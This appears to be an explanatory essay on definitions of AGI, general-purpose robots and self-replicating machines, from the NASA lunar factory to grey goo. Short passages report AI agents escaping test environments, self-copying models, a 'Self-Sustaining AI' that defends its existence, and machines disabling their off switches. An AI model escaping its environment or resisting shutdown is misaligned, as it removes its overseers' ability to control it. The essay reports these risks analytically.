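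Reliability would take the most time to test. A robot would have to complete 300 trials in a row for the tester to be about 95% confident that its true success rate was at least 99%. Testing thirty chores this way would take 9,000 trials, or 750 hours of robot time at five minutes each, not counting the time to reset the room between trials. The tester could run several robots at once, but would also want some trials in occupied homes, where pets and children move about. Those trials raise questions of injury and privacy that trials in an empty rental do not.

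## AGI without a body: the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues

A robot could pass every stage of such a test without coming any closer to AGI as *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it. Under that definition, an AGI matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, meaning the breadth and depth of the adult's abilities. A chess program falls short however well it plays, because it lacks breadth.

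### Ten mental abilities

The definition is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of results on mental tests. They looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and treated each group as a sign of one broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten such abilities and made each worth 10% of an "AGI score", where 100% means AGI.

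| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and limited flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Watch a film and answer questions about it | 2% | 4% |
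| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and don't invent facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

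Each ability's share of the total score is divided among its parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is split into 4% for induction (working out a rule from examples), 2% for deduction, 2% for understanding what other people know, 1% for planning and 1% for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 lost half the marks for induction and the full 1% for adapting.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but they set no official exam. Anyone can test an AI with the best material available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers, but two testers could give the same model different scores.

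Hendrycks and colleagues left motor skills and touch out of the score because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its motors and sensors. The underlying theory doesn't require this omission. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of the theory includes touch, the sense of movement and physical coordination among its 16 broad abilities.

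A few of the tests come close to physical work. In one, the AI must work out which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase. In another, it must say whether the fridge is to the left or right of someone facing the kitchen window. But visual reasoning is worth only 2% of the score and planning only 1%, so an AI that failed at both would make a poor household robot but could still score 97%.

### What the scores leave out

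A single total can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI that scores 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage. It would have a kind of amnesia and need to relearn its job in every session. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the same objection to averaging and proposes measures that give less credit for strengths when there are large gaps. If a tester multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root instead of adding them, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 would score zero, because each has a zero in at least one area.

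The published scores are now old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* still used GPT-5's score of 57% in April that year.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, would almost certainly score higher. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The puzzles require the induction and adaptation that GPT-5 lacked. The scores are weaker evidence of how well it would handle housework, because the puzzle worlds are closed and predictable, as the benchmark's organisers told Live Science (*OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*).

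Astra's long-term memory is harder to score. Astra controlled a two-armed robot far better with a running record of its moves than without one, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call such a record a "capability contortion", their term for using one strength to make up for a missing ability. They doubt that long records can replace real memory over days or weeks, which is about how long a household robot would need to remember where things go.

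Adam Khoja, who worked on the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) thought that ordinary engineering would close most of the gaps but that memory storage needed a breakthrough.

### Do other definitions need a body?

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, grade AI by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. An AI can rate high on one measure and low on the other. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The lowest level of AGI, "emerging", means being at least as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Towards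 Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places ChatGPT and its rivals of the time at this level. Higher levels compare the AI with skilled adults.

*Levels of AGI* treats physical ability as making a system more general, but does not require it for AGI. Morris and colleagues leave open the possibility that an AI needs a body to learn some of the knowledge of the world it must have, even for purely mental tasks.

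In March 2026 a Google DeepMind team that included Morris proposed a more detailed measure in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). They object that earlier measures lack solid comparisons with people. They would give the same tasks to an AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report the AI's rank among them on each of ten faculties. One faculty, "generation", covers the production of speech, text and motor movements. The team has not yet used the method to score a real system.

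Economic definitions of AGI are more likely to require a body. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that this leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Cleaning, nursing and building are economically valuable, so if they count, OpenAI may need robots to meet its own definition. In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson similarly wanted to judge machines by whether they could do the jobs that people are paid to do, as Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* recounts.

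Hendrycks and colleagues keep economic value separate from their definition of AGI, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. They use the term "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost every task better and more cheaply than people. Unlike their definition of AGI, this term covers physical tasks.

The choice of definition matters when people announce that AGI has arrived. After Astra's release, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there", and NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang agreed that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society, neither specified a definition or a test.

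### The coffee test

The best-known test that does need a body started as a prediction. In ABC News' *Three Minutes With Steve Wozniak*, the Apple co-founder said that nobody would ever see a robot make a cup of coffee. He reasoned that people spend 10 or 20 years learning everything the job involves, such as finding the kitchen in a strange house and recognising the coffee machine, and that no one could program all of it.

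The Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* turned this into a test for "embodied AGI". A robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home. It has to ring or knock, explain itself to the householder, find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, and make the coffee. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's developers.

Robots can now do parts of this. π∗0.6 made espresso for 13 hours, but at a station where it had practised. HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech, is better at finding its way around. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes a test of HomeBody on a small Unitree humanoid, in a kitchen the robot had never seen. Astra chose where the robot should look, built a digital copy of the room as a memory, and then selected from five ready-made skills, such as grasping and opening a drawer. The robot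 gathered bags of coffee and threw out spoiled milk. However, it stood still for long periods while waiting for Astra, its finger motors tended to overheat, and the team has shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen.

The coffee test suits general-purpose robots better than it suits AGI. An AI with a perfect score under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues would fail the test if it had no body. A robot might pass after thousands of hours of practice in strangers' kitchens and still be unable to write a letter or even make tea.

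### Is AGI a useful idea at all?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that the whole concept of AGI is flawed. They first claim that people are not general. In their view, evolution fitted humans to a narrow range of tasks that helped them survive, and people seem general to themselves only because they can't see what they are missing. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, plays badly compared with a computer.

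If that is right, a definition based on human abilities doesn't describe general intelligence. A definition that covers every possible task doesn't work either, because no system with limited time and energy could be good at all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to beat people at anything they do and learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns.

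Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disagrees. He argues that a brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything that a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people never have enough of these.

Much of this dispute is about the word "general". Hendrycks and colleagues claim only to measure whether an AI matches a person, which can be useful to know whether or not people are general. The emphasis on learning speed is more helpful, especially for robots, because nobody can test a household robot on every chore in advance.

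Goldfeder and colleagues also predict that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry is very unlikely to beat specialists at either. The evidence from robots is mixed. Physical Intelligence's general model π0.7 matched the company's specialist models at their own tasks, although it had learned from their recordings. But Claude Opus 5, a general model from Anthropic, took seven minutes to put a block in a bowl covered with paper, while a specialised robot model took seven seconds, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

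### Would AGI bring general-purpose robots?

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that it would. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, defines AGI as an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. His argument has three parts:

- An AI that can do every remote job must be able to reason about space, predict how objects behave, control things in real time and keep learning. Mechanical engineers and animators need such skills, for example. An AI with these skills could also operate a machine.
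- Suitable machines already exist. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have performed surgery and built underwater structures by remote control. The machines could do the work, but each needed a skilled person to control it.
- The machines would be cheap. If a robot costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces labour at $30 an hour, it pays for itself in six weeks.

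The first part is stronger than it may look. Steering a robot from a distance is a remote job, so an AI that matches people at every remote job can steer a robot as well as a human operator. This conclusion follows less easily from the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, because its tests involve very little real-time control. An AI could score 100% on them and still fumble a cup when steering a robot.

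The payback figure is optimistic because it leaves out repairs, electricity and the cost of running the AI, and because today's robots can't work around the clock. The cooling breaks that Unitree's G1 needs would alone lengthen the payback period from 6 weeks to between 8 and 12, which would still make the robot a very good investment.

Astra provides some evidence for Binder's view. OpenAI designed it mainly to use computers, but when an employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some brushes, it painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge on the fifth try. According to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), in such experiments Astra uses the camera images to determine where the gripper should go, and conventional software calculates how to turn each joint.

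General models have quickly become better at controlling robots. In July 2026 Anthropic tested general models on a standard set of robot-arm tasks, and the best succeeded 5.5% of the time, compared with 86% for a specialised model. Two months later, Astra briefly led another robot benchmark, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5. When the independent evaluator Robocurve had Astra put a block in a bowl, it succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts (95%). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had succeeded in 5%.

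Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that OpenAI moved its robotics researchers into its main research group in November because it had found that its general models could control robots. OpenAI is also under pressure to cut costs, so the decision is weaker evidence than the experiments.

### Data, touch and reliability

The strongest reasons for doubt concern physical skill. Robocurve also asked Astra to fit a round puzzle piece into its slot, and Astra succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts. This task takes fine control of contact and force, unlike placing a block in a bowl, which leaves room for error.

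A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a similar weakness. In November the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid by writing code, while separate software kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, completing 61 of 100 attempts. All nine models could steer the robot through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed only five dishes in total across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

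One cause is a shortage of data. The web is full of text and video, but these contain almost no record of how hard someone pressed or when an object began to slip. OpenAI closed its first robotics team in 2020 partly because it had so little robot data. The shortage may ease as more robots go to work. One Californian robotics executive told the Hindustan Times that 10,000 robots could collect data much faster than YouTube gains videos. But companies must first build robots good enough for customers to want that many.

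Touch is a problem for hardware as well as software. People can find a grain of sand with their fingertips, and no robot hand comes close, according to Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics lab at New York University. Binder argues that intelligence can make up for crude hands. People who have lost a hand have farmed and welded with a split hook, two rigid fingers that feel nothing. This argument works for many jobs, but not for those that depend on touch, such as checking a patient for a lump.

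Speed seems easier to fix. Astra can pause for seconds before each movement, and when someone let it directly control a four-legged robot's walking, at 50 commands a second, the robot kept going for only five seconds. But much of the delay comes from the software around the model. Robocurve gave Astra tools to adjust the arm's speed and send several commands at once, then asked it to stand three bottles upright. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, up from 5 out of 10. The average AI cost per attempt fell from $164 to under $13, which is what a person earning $30 an hour would be paid for 25 minutes of work.

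Reliability may take the longest to achieve. A robot has to repeat a task hundreds of times a day for years, perhaps in a greasy kitchen or a dusty factory. An AGI could design better joints and predict when they will wear out, but engineers would still have to run some of those joints for months to test them. AGI would therefore probably lead to general-purpose robots, but with a delay while people, or the AI, built and tested them. Binder expects it to take a few years to go from almost no robots to tens of millions.

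### Does a general-purpose robot need AGI?

Some robots already do several kinds of work with very limited reasoning. Robots controlled by the model π0.7 can fold laundry, make coffee and assemble boxes, but the model could not be expected to explain a contract. Such models are small. π0 has 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and the largest robot models in wide use have about 15 billion. Understanding Robots puts Astra's size in the trillions of parameters. A small model can run on or near the robot and respond quickly, but it stores less knowledge about the world and is worse at planning long jobs.

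Small models are also getting better at new tasks. In August 2026 the start-ups Generalist and Skild both showed models that could do a task after a single human demonstration. Generalist's model also removed, without being told to, a sheet of paper from a bowl before putting a block in it.

A robot could therefore meet the working definition of "general-purpose" and still score very badly on the ten mental abilities. It might do thirty chores and learn another without being able to do algebra, hold a conversation or recognise a tune.

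General reasoning matters more as the work becomes less predictable. A robot that tidies a kitchen has to put sour milk in the bin, but not medicine. It could learn each such rule from demonstrations, but a model trained on the web already contains thousands of them. That model can run remotely. HomeBody, for instance, uses Astra over the internet and computes the arm's movements on a gaming laptop. The robot loses most of its judgement when the connection fails, so some researchers expect robots to keep a small model on board.

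A general-purpose robot needs AGI only if "general-purpose" means able to do any job a person can do, as Geordie Rose of Sanctuary AI defines it, or if the robot must reach the highest level of Wang and Sun's scale, which includes human-like thinking by definition.

### Copying software and building machines

AGI and general-purpose robots also carry different risks, because software spreads much faster than machines. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in hours at most. Each copy needs powerful chips to run, but data centres already have many of these chips. A robot fleet grows only as fast as factories can make motors, batteries and hands.

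Researchers have tested whether AI models can copy themselves to other computers. A model that does this copies software onto hardware that people built, but it doesn't build a machine. Its closure, as the first section uses the term, is close to zero because it supplies none of its own chips or electricity.

Software can still do harm without a body. Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) summarises reports that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments and into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Hendrycks and colleagues list several dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI. One could attack power grids and banks. Another, "Self-Sustaining AI", could keep itself running indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. It might do this without robots, by renting computers and paying people.

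A robot mostly endangers what is within its reach. It can drop a pan on someone's foot, or fall down the stairs onto a child. In a separate experiment by Artificial Analysis, seven of the models broke a dish at least once while handling it, even though they had information that it was fragile. Such accidents are serious, but each happens in one place, and someone nearby may be able to switch the robot off, which is much easier than finding and deleting every copy of a stolen model.

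The difference shrinks when many robots run the same software. A faulty update could cause the same accident in thousands of homes on the same day, and an intruder who took control of the developer's servers might be able to move every robot in the fleet. A hostile AGI could also do this with existing robots, but to get more of them it would need mines, refineries and assembly lines, or people willing to run them.

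## NASA's 1980 design for a self-replicating lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team spent ten weeks designing a lunar factory that would mine and refine materials and assemble them into a copy of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the results. NASA never built the factory, but the team's calculations are still useful because they show what a machine needs in order to copy itself from raw soil.

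### Von Neumann's automaton

The team took the design's logic from John von Neumann. His stockroom machine was an informal sketch, so he also worked on a version he could treat mathematically, set in an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. A machine is a pattern of states, and it builds another machine by changing the states of empty squares nearby.

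The machine has four parts. The constructor, $A$, reads a description and builds whatever it specifies. The copier, $B$, duplicates a description without acting on it. The controller, $C$, runs the other two in the right order. The fourth part is a description of the other three. If $M = A + B + C$ is the machinery and $\phi(M)$ is its description, one cycle goes as follows:

1. The constructor reads $\phi(M)$ and builds a second $M$, which can't do anything yet because it has no instructions.
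2. The copier makes a second $\phi(M)$.
3. The controller puts the new description into the new machine and switches it on.

The result is two complete machines:

$$M + \phi(M) \;\longrightarrow\; \big[M + \phi(M)\big] + \big[M + \phi(M)\big]$$

The description serves as instructions in step 1 and as something to copy in step 2. This solves an old puzzle. A machine that builds a complete copy of itself seems to need a description that includes the description itself, and so on forever. In von Neumann's scheme, $\phi(M)$ describes only the machinery, and the copier duplicates $\phi(M)$ for the new machine. The copier doesn't have to interpret the symbols, just as a photocopier can duplicate a recipe without following it.

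Living cells do much the same, reading their DNA to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann worked out the scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

Because the description is both followed and copied, later generations inherit copying mistakes but not construction mistakes. If the constructor fits an arm crookedly, the new machine still carries a correct description, so its own offspring will be normal. If the copier makes a mistake, the new machine is normal, but its descendants are built from the altered description. Most copying mistakes would do harm, but an occasional useful one would let the machines evolve.

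A self-replicating machine doesn't need a stored description. Freitas and Gilbreath discuss designs by the theorist Laing in which a machine inspects itself piece by piece and builds a duplicate from what it finds. Such a machine would also copy the crooked arm. The NASA team preferred a stored program because it was simpler.

### Universal constructors and simple copiers

Von Neumann's constructor is universal, which means it can build any machine its kit of parts allows, as long as it has a description of that machine. It copies itself only when someone gives it its own description, and it can also build machines that can't build anything.

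A machine can also replicate without being universal. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a row of identical robots, each complete except for a fuse. A working robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up. In a sense the robot has reproduced, but almost all the work went into making the neighbour beforehand. At the other extreme, they imagine a machine that could build its copy out of a hot gas of mixed atoms.

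Real replicators fall somewhere between the two, so it makes sense to ask what a replicator starts from before judging how impressive it is. Freitas and Gilbreath suggested measuring a task's difficulty by the length of the shortest program that can do it. They estimated that the lunar factory would need at most about $10^{12}$ bits, or 125 gigabytes. That much storage was state of the art in 1980 and now fits on a memory stick.

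A universal constructor also differs from a general-purpose robot. It can make a wide range of products, including dishwashers, but it may need known parts and an orderly place to work, so it might be unable to load a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### The seed factory

The team considered two designs. In one, each factory builds three complete copies and then makes useful products, so one factory becomes 40 after three generations (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). In the other, a small "seed" lands on the Moon and grows. Freitas and Zachary (1981) distinguish this growth, which adds mass to the original factory, from replication, which produces a separate copy. The seed was meant to grow first, but it could also build new seeds and send them elsewhere.

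The seed has a mass of 100 tonnes, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have delivered to the lunar surface. Once unpacked, it forms a disc 120 metres across. The table gives the team's estimates for a seed that can make 100 tonnes of its own components in a year.

| Part | What it does | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | Help mobile robots find their position | 1 |
| Five paving robots | Melt soil into a solid floor with focused sunlight | 12 |
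| Mining robots | Dig and haul soil, and take away waste | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Extracts metals, silicon, oxygen and other materials | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication | Casts parts from metal and molten rock, and finishes them with lasers | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly | Stores parts, puts machines together, and installs and repairs them | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | Coordinates the work | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies power and covers the site | 22 |
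| **Total** | | **63.1–145.6** |

The mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory. In the chemical plant, an electric field sorts the powdered soil into minerals, and hydrofluoric acid helps break them down. The fabrication machines turn the materials into parts, and robots assemble the parts into more machinery. Meanwhile, the mining robots dump the waste along the inner edge of the pit and the paving robots cover it, which gives the factory room to expand.

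The team assumed a replication time of one year and estimated the machinery needed to meet it. This was a working year, which Freitas and Gilbreath count as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would be idle during the two-week lunar nights. If the seed weighed 146 tonnes and still made 100 tonnes per working year, it would take about three calendar years to produce its own mass. The 100-tonne figure was also partly a convention, since the former NASA administrator Robert Frosch had already used it in speeches.

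Setting up takes the first working year. After that, the amount of machinery doubles every working year, so after $T$ working years there are

$$N = 2^{T-1}$$

seeds' worth of machinery, with an annual output of $100N$ tonnes. (The report prints a different formula for output, but it contradicts the report's own table.) After 11 working years, or 22 calendar years, there would be 1,024 seeds' worth, making 102,400 tonnes a year. Growth would be faster if all the machines worked together on each new unit, because each unit would start contributing sooner. The total would then grow about 2.7-fold each working year instead of doubling.

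Neither rate could last, because about three billion seeds would cover the Moon's whole surface, and simple doubling would produce that many in about 65 calendar years. A later section covers growth rates on Earth.

### Four kinds of closure

For a single percentage, closure hides a lot of detail. A self-replicating factory needs all of the following:

- **Materials closure:** it can extract every element and chemical it needs from its surroundings.
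- **Parts closure:** it can make all its components, including those of the machines that make the components.
- **Energy closure:** it can produce enough power in a usable form, and build more generating capacity as it grows.
- **Information closure:** it can control the whole process without outside direction. A factory that people operate from Earth lacks this.

*Are self replicating machines feasible* notes that *full* closure requires the factory to make every part of itself and every tool needed to make those parts. The factory must also make enough of each part, fast enough. A factory that could make only one ball bearing a week would hardly grow.

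Parts closure is difficult because filling one gap can open another. Suppose the factory can't make bearings. Adding a grinding machine solves that problem, but the grinding machine contains a precision spindle, which the factory may not be able to make either. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that the list of parts stays finite only if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new kind of part. If a factory starts with $n$ kinds of part and each requires $r$ new kinds on average, the total is

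$$n + nr + nr^2 + \dots = \frac{n}{1-r} \qquad (r < 1)$$

A factory that started with 1,000 kinds of part would end up with 2,000 if $r$ were 0.5 and 10,000 if $r$ were 0.9. If $r$ were 1 or more, the number of kinds would grow without limit.

The team argued that a closed set of machines must exist, because human industry as a whole already makes all its own machines. But human industry has millions of workers and weighs far more than 100 tonnes. Freitas and Gilbreath concede that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" can be.

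Materials closure is easier to calculate. For each element $n$, the factory has to dig up

$$R_n = \frac{O_n}{E_n I_n}$$

kilograms of soil per kilogram of new machinery. $O_n$ is the element's share of the machinery, $I_n$ is its share of the soil, and $E_n$ is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team took to be 0.93. The soil of the dark lunar plains is 13.2% iron, so machinery that was 20% iron would need only 1.6 kg of soil per kilogram. Chlorine makes up just 25.6 parts per million of the soil. If the machinery needed even 0.1% chlorine, the factory would have to process 42 kg. (The two shares of the machinery are invented.)

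The scarcest element determines how much soil the factory has to dig. Using the same mix of 84 elements as US industry would take 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery. The team's chemists reduced the list to 18 elements, which lowered the requirement to 45 kg. Their factory would use aluminium wire, because lunar soil contains very little copper.

For both mixes, the factory could reach 90% closure with no more than 14 kg of soil. Most of the digging would be for the last few per cent of closure. Freitas and Gilbreath considered full closure possible in principle, but thought it might be cheaper to import 5–10% from Earth. They call these imports "vitamin parts" because the factory needs them in small amounts but can't make them. Likely examples are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Earlier studies of space factories that didn't copy themselves had put achievable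 closure at 90–96%.

The design has no definite list of imports, and it's doubtful that the seed could have made its own chips. The lowest estimate for fabrication, 137 kg, can't include a chip plant, which would weigh 7 tonnes according to one of the study's appendices. The team admitted that checking every element in every machine was beyond the scope of a summer study.

The plan was to increase closure in stages. A robot arm would first assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, as in the experiments described in the next section. The copy would then have to build another copy, to prove that it had the same ability. Later versions would start from metal bars and sheets, and finally from ore.

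### What the missing 5% adds up to

Suppose a 100-tonne factory has 95% closure by mass. Each copy then needs 5 tonnes of imports, which sounds manageable. For a factory of mass $m$ with closure $c$, the imports needed for $k$ doublings are

$$(1-c)\,m\,(2^k - 1)$$

Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024. The 1,023 new copies need 5,115 tonnes of imports, or about 205 deliveries the size of an Apollo payload. Half of the total, 2,560 tonnes, goes into the last doubling.

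If the supplier can't keep up, growth stops being exponential. With 100 tonnes of imports per working year, the factories can make at most 20 copies a year. Their number can double until it reaches 32, but after that it grows by only 20 a year. Reaching 1,024 would take about 55 working years of copying instead of 10.

Percentages by mass also understate how much the factory depends on its supplier. Chips might make up a tiny part of its mass, but a factory with 99.9% closure and no chips would produce only inert machinery. Whoever supplies the chips can therefore slow or stop the factory's growth.

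A manufacturer could create such a dependence on purpose. Freitas and Gilbreath suggest selling a "mule" factory, which makes products but lacks some software or process that it needs to copy itself. They doubt this would work for long, because they expect a black market to sell "bootstrap kits" that restore the missing ability.

Chips are a better point of control than software, since anyone can copy a stolen program but very few companies can make advanced chips. But chips are light enough to stockpile easily. If each factory needed 10 kg of them, a 10-tonne shipment would supply 1,000 copies. The supplier would also lose control if the factories became able to make their own chips or could get them from another source.

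### Grey goo

The NASA team also worried about losing control. Freitas and Gilbreath warn that a freely replicating system on Earth might compete with people for land and energy or smother them in waste. They propose several safeguards, including a command in the stored program that ends replication after a set number of generations, a remote signal that cuts the power, and "predator" machines that dismantle surplus replicators.

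The NASA team also asked what abilities a machine would need to find and disable its own off switch. They concluded that it would at least have to form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs and rebuild its own hardware, but they didn't know whether those abilities would be enough.

The best-known runaway scenario involves much smaller machines. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler imagined a molecule-sized replicator in a bottle of chemicals that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion replicators, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if the chemicals didn't run out long before then. He also described tougher replicators that could feed on almost anything, spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. He used the term "grey goo" to emphasize that replicators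 could outcompete life without being better in any way people care about.

Grey goo took up only two paragraphs and a note in the book, but the magazine *Omni* popularised it the same year. In 2004 Drexler said, "I wish I had never used the term 'gray goo'." He thought the term had raised fears that hindered research on nanotechnology that doesn't replicate.

Energy use is one good reason to think that a runaway would be slower and less likely than originally suggested. The NASA team estimated that the lunar seed would use 1.7 megawatts to make 100 tonnes of machinery in a working year. If it ran continuously, it would use about 540 megajoules per kilogram of machinery, more than ten times the energy in a kilogram of petrol. Molecular machines might need far less, as bacteria do, but they would still need energy from sunlight or food. They would also give off heat, so the faster they multiplied,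 the easier they would be to detect.

Self-replicating machines are also limited by the materials available. Living things consist mainly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, so a replicator that needed a lot of aluminium could not get enough from plants and animals. Even one made mainly of those four elements could run short of a trace ingredient, as the lunar factory might run short of chlorine.

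The most practical reply is that manufacturers don't need a machine that could replicate out of control. Drexler's later designs look more like ordinary factories, with specialised machines in fixed positions and conveyor belts between them. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that even a manufacturing system that grows exponentially doesn't need machines that replicate using their own energy sources. A system that depends on supplied inputs, like the replicator in the bottle, stops working when the supply is cut off.

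The chemist Richard Smalley argued, more fundamentally, that the laws of chemistry rule out molecular replicators with abilities very different from those of living things. Even if he was right, tiny replicators can live on what they find, as bacteria do. Bacteria haven't turned the planet to dust, which suggests that competition and scarcity are strong limits, but some still cause epidemics. These replies make an accidental grey goo seem unlikely, but they're much less reassuring about someone building a dangerous replicator as a weapon, which Drexler also considered a more serious concern.

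### What would make a replicator dangerous

A replicator can spread out of control only if it can use materials and energy found in the wild and needs nothing from people. The lunar factory would run on lunar soil and sunlight, but with 95% closure it could not keep copying itself without vitamin parts from Earth. A replicator with full closure that could use only purified chemicals could not spread outside the laboratory.

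Heritable variation makes runaway replication harder to contain. A replicator that copied itself perfectly could still consume everything within reach, but engineers could at least study it and plan for what it does. If a replicator's description can change and its offspring inherit the changes, natural selection begins. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a machine that neglects its other work to copy itself. Its descendants would inherit this trait and might soon outnumber the other machines. Selection would also favour any machine that lost the command to stop after a set number of generations.

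Engineers can make accidental changes rare by checking each copied program against the original. But the NASA team considered letting machines add useful information to their programs while operating and pass it on to their copies. That would help a factory adapt to new terrain, but it would also create more variation for selection to act on.

| | Lives on what it finds | Needs no outside supply | Passes on changes | Has general-purpose skill |
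|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grey goo | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| Lunar factory with 95% closure | Yes | No | Only if its program can change | In part |
| Household robot | No | No | No, since it has no offspring | Yes |

General-purpose skill isn't one of the dangerous features. Bacteria replicate without it, and a robot that could do every household chore would still stop when its battery ran down unless it could recharge itself. Skill could matter indirectly, because versatile robots might replace many of the specialised machines in a self-replicating factory, making closure easier to achieve. Even then, the factory would need ore, power and chips, and people could cut off any of these that it couldn't get for itself.

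## A modular robot that assembles a copy of itself: the 2026 Columbia experiment

In October 2026, a group at Columbia University reported a robot that assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, a version of the NASA team's planned first step. The robot is made of identical magnetic modules, and a person steered it. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) describes how the robot collected spare modules, which then folded into a second robot and broke away.

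### One module, two bodies

Each module consists of two rigid triangular segments connected by a pair of motorised joints. Each joint turns about 90 degrees, which lets the module fold from a flat shape into a three-dimensional one. The hollow segments hold a battery, two motors and a small Arduino controller. Each end of the module has five magnets and can attach to either end of any other module.

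Three modules make a "trilobite", which has a segmented body and a short tail. Five make a "seal" with a pair of rear flippers. Each robot can step forward and turn left or right.

The seal makes a copy of itself as follows:

1. The parent starts with five loose modules scattered around it.
2. A human operator watches the robot and steers it to each module in turn, sending one command at a time from a web browser. When the parent gets close enough, the magnets snap together.
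3. After the fifth pick-up, all ten modules form one body. The new modules still lie flat.
4. The new modules fold into the shape of a seal while still attached to the parent.
5. The operator starts a stored separation routine. The two seals move against each other until the magnets between them let go, while the other connections hold.

The operator then drove the new seal through several turns to show that it could move independently. The trilobite made a copy in the same way from three loose modules.

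Zhang and colleagues call the process budding because the parent keeps all its original modules. It also looks like a cell dividing, since parent and offspring are the same size.

### What counts as a copy

Zhang and colleagues treat each robot as a network, with modules as points and magnetic connections as lines between them. If $G_p$ is the parent's network after separation, $G_o$ is the offspring's, and $G_n^{\star}$ is the design for a robot with $n$ modules, structural reproduction requires

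$$G_p \simeq G_o \simeq G_n^{\star}, \qquad |V(G_p)| = |V(G_o)| = n$$

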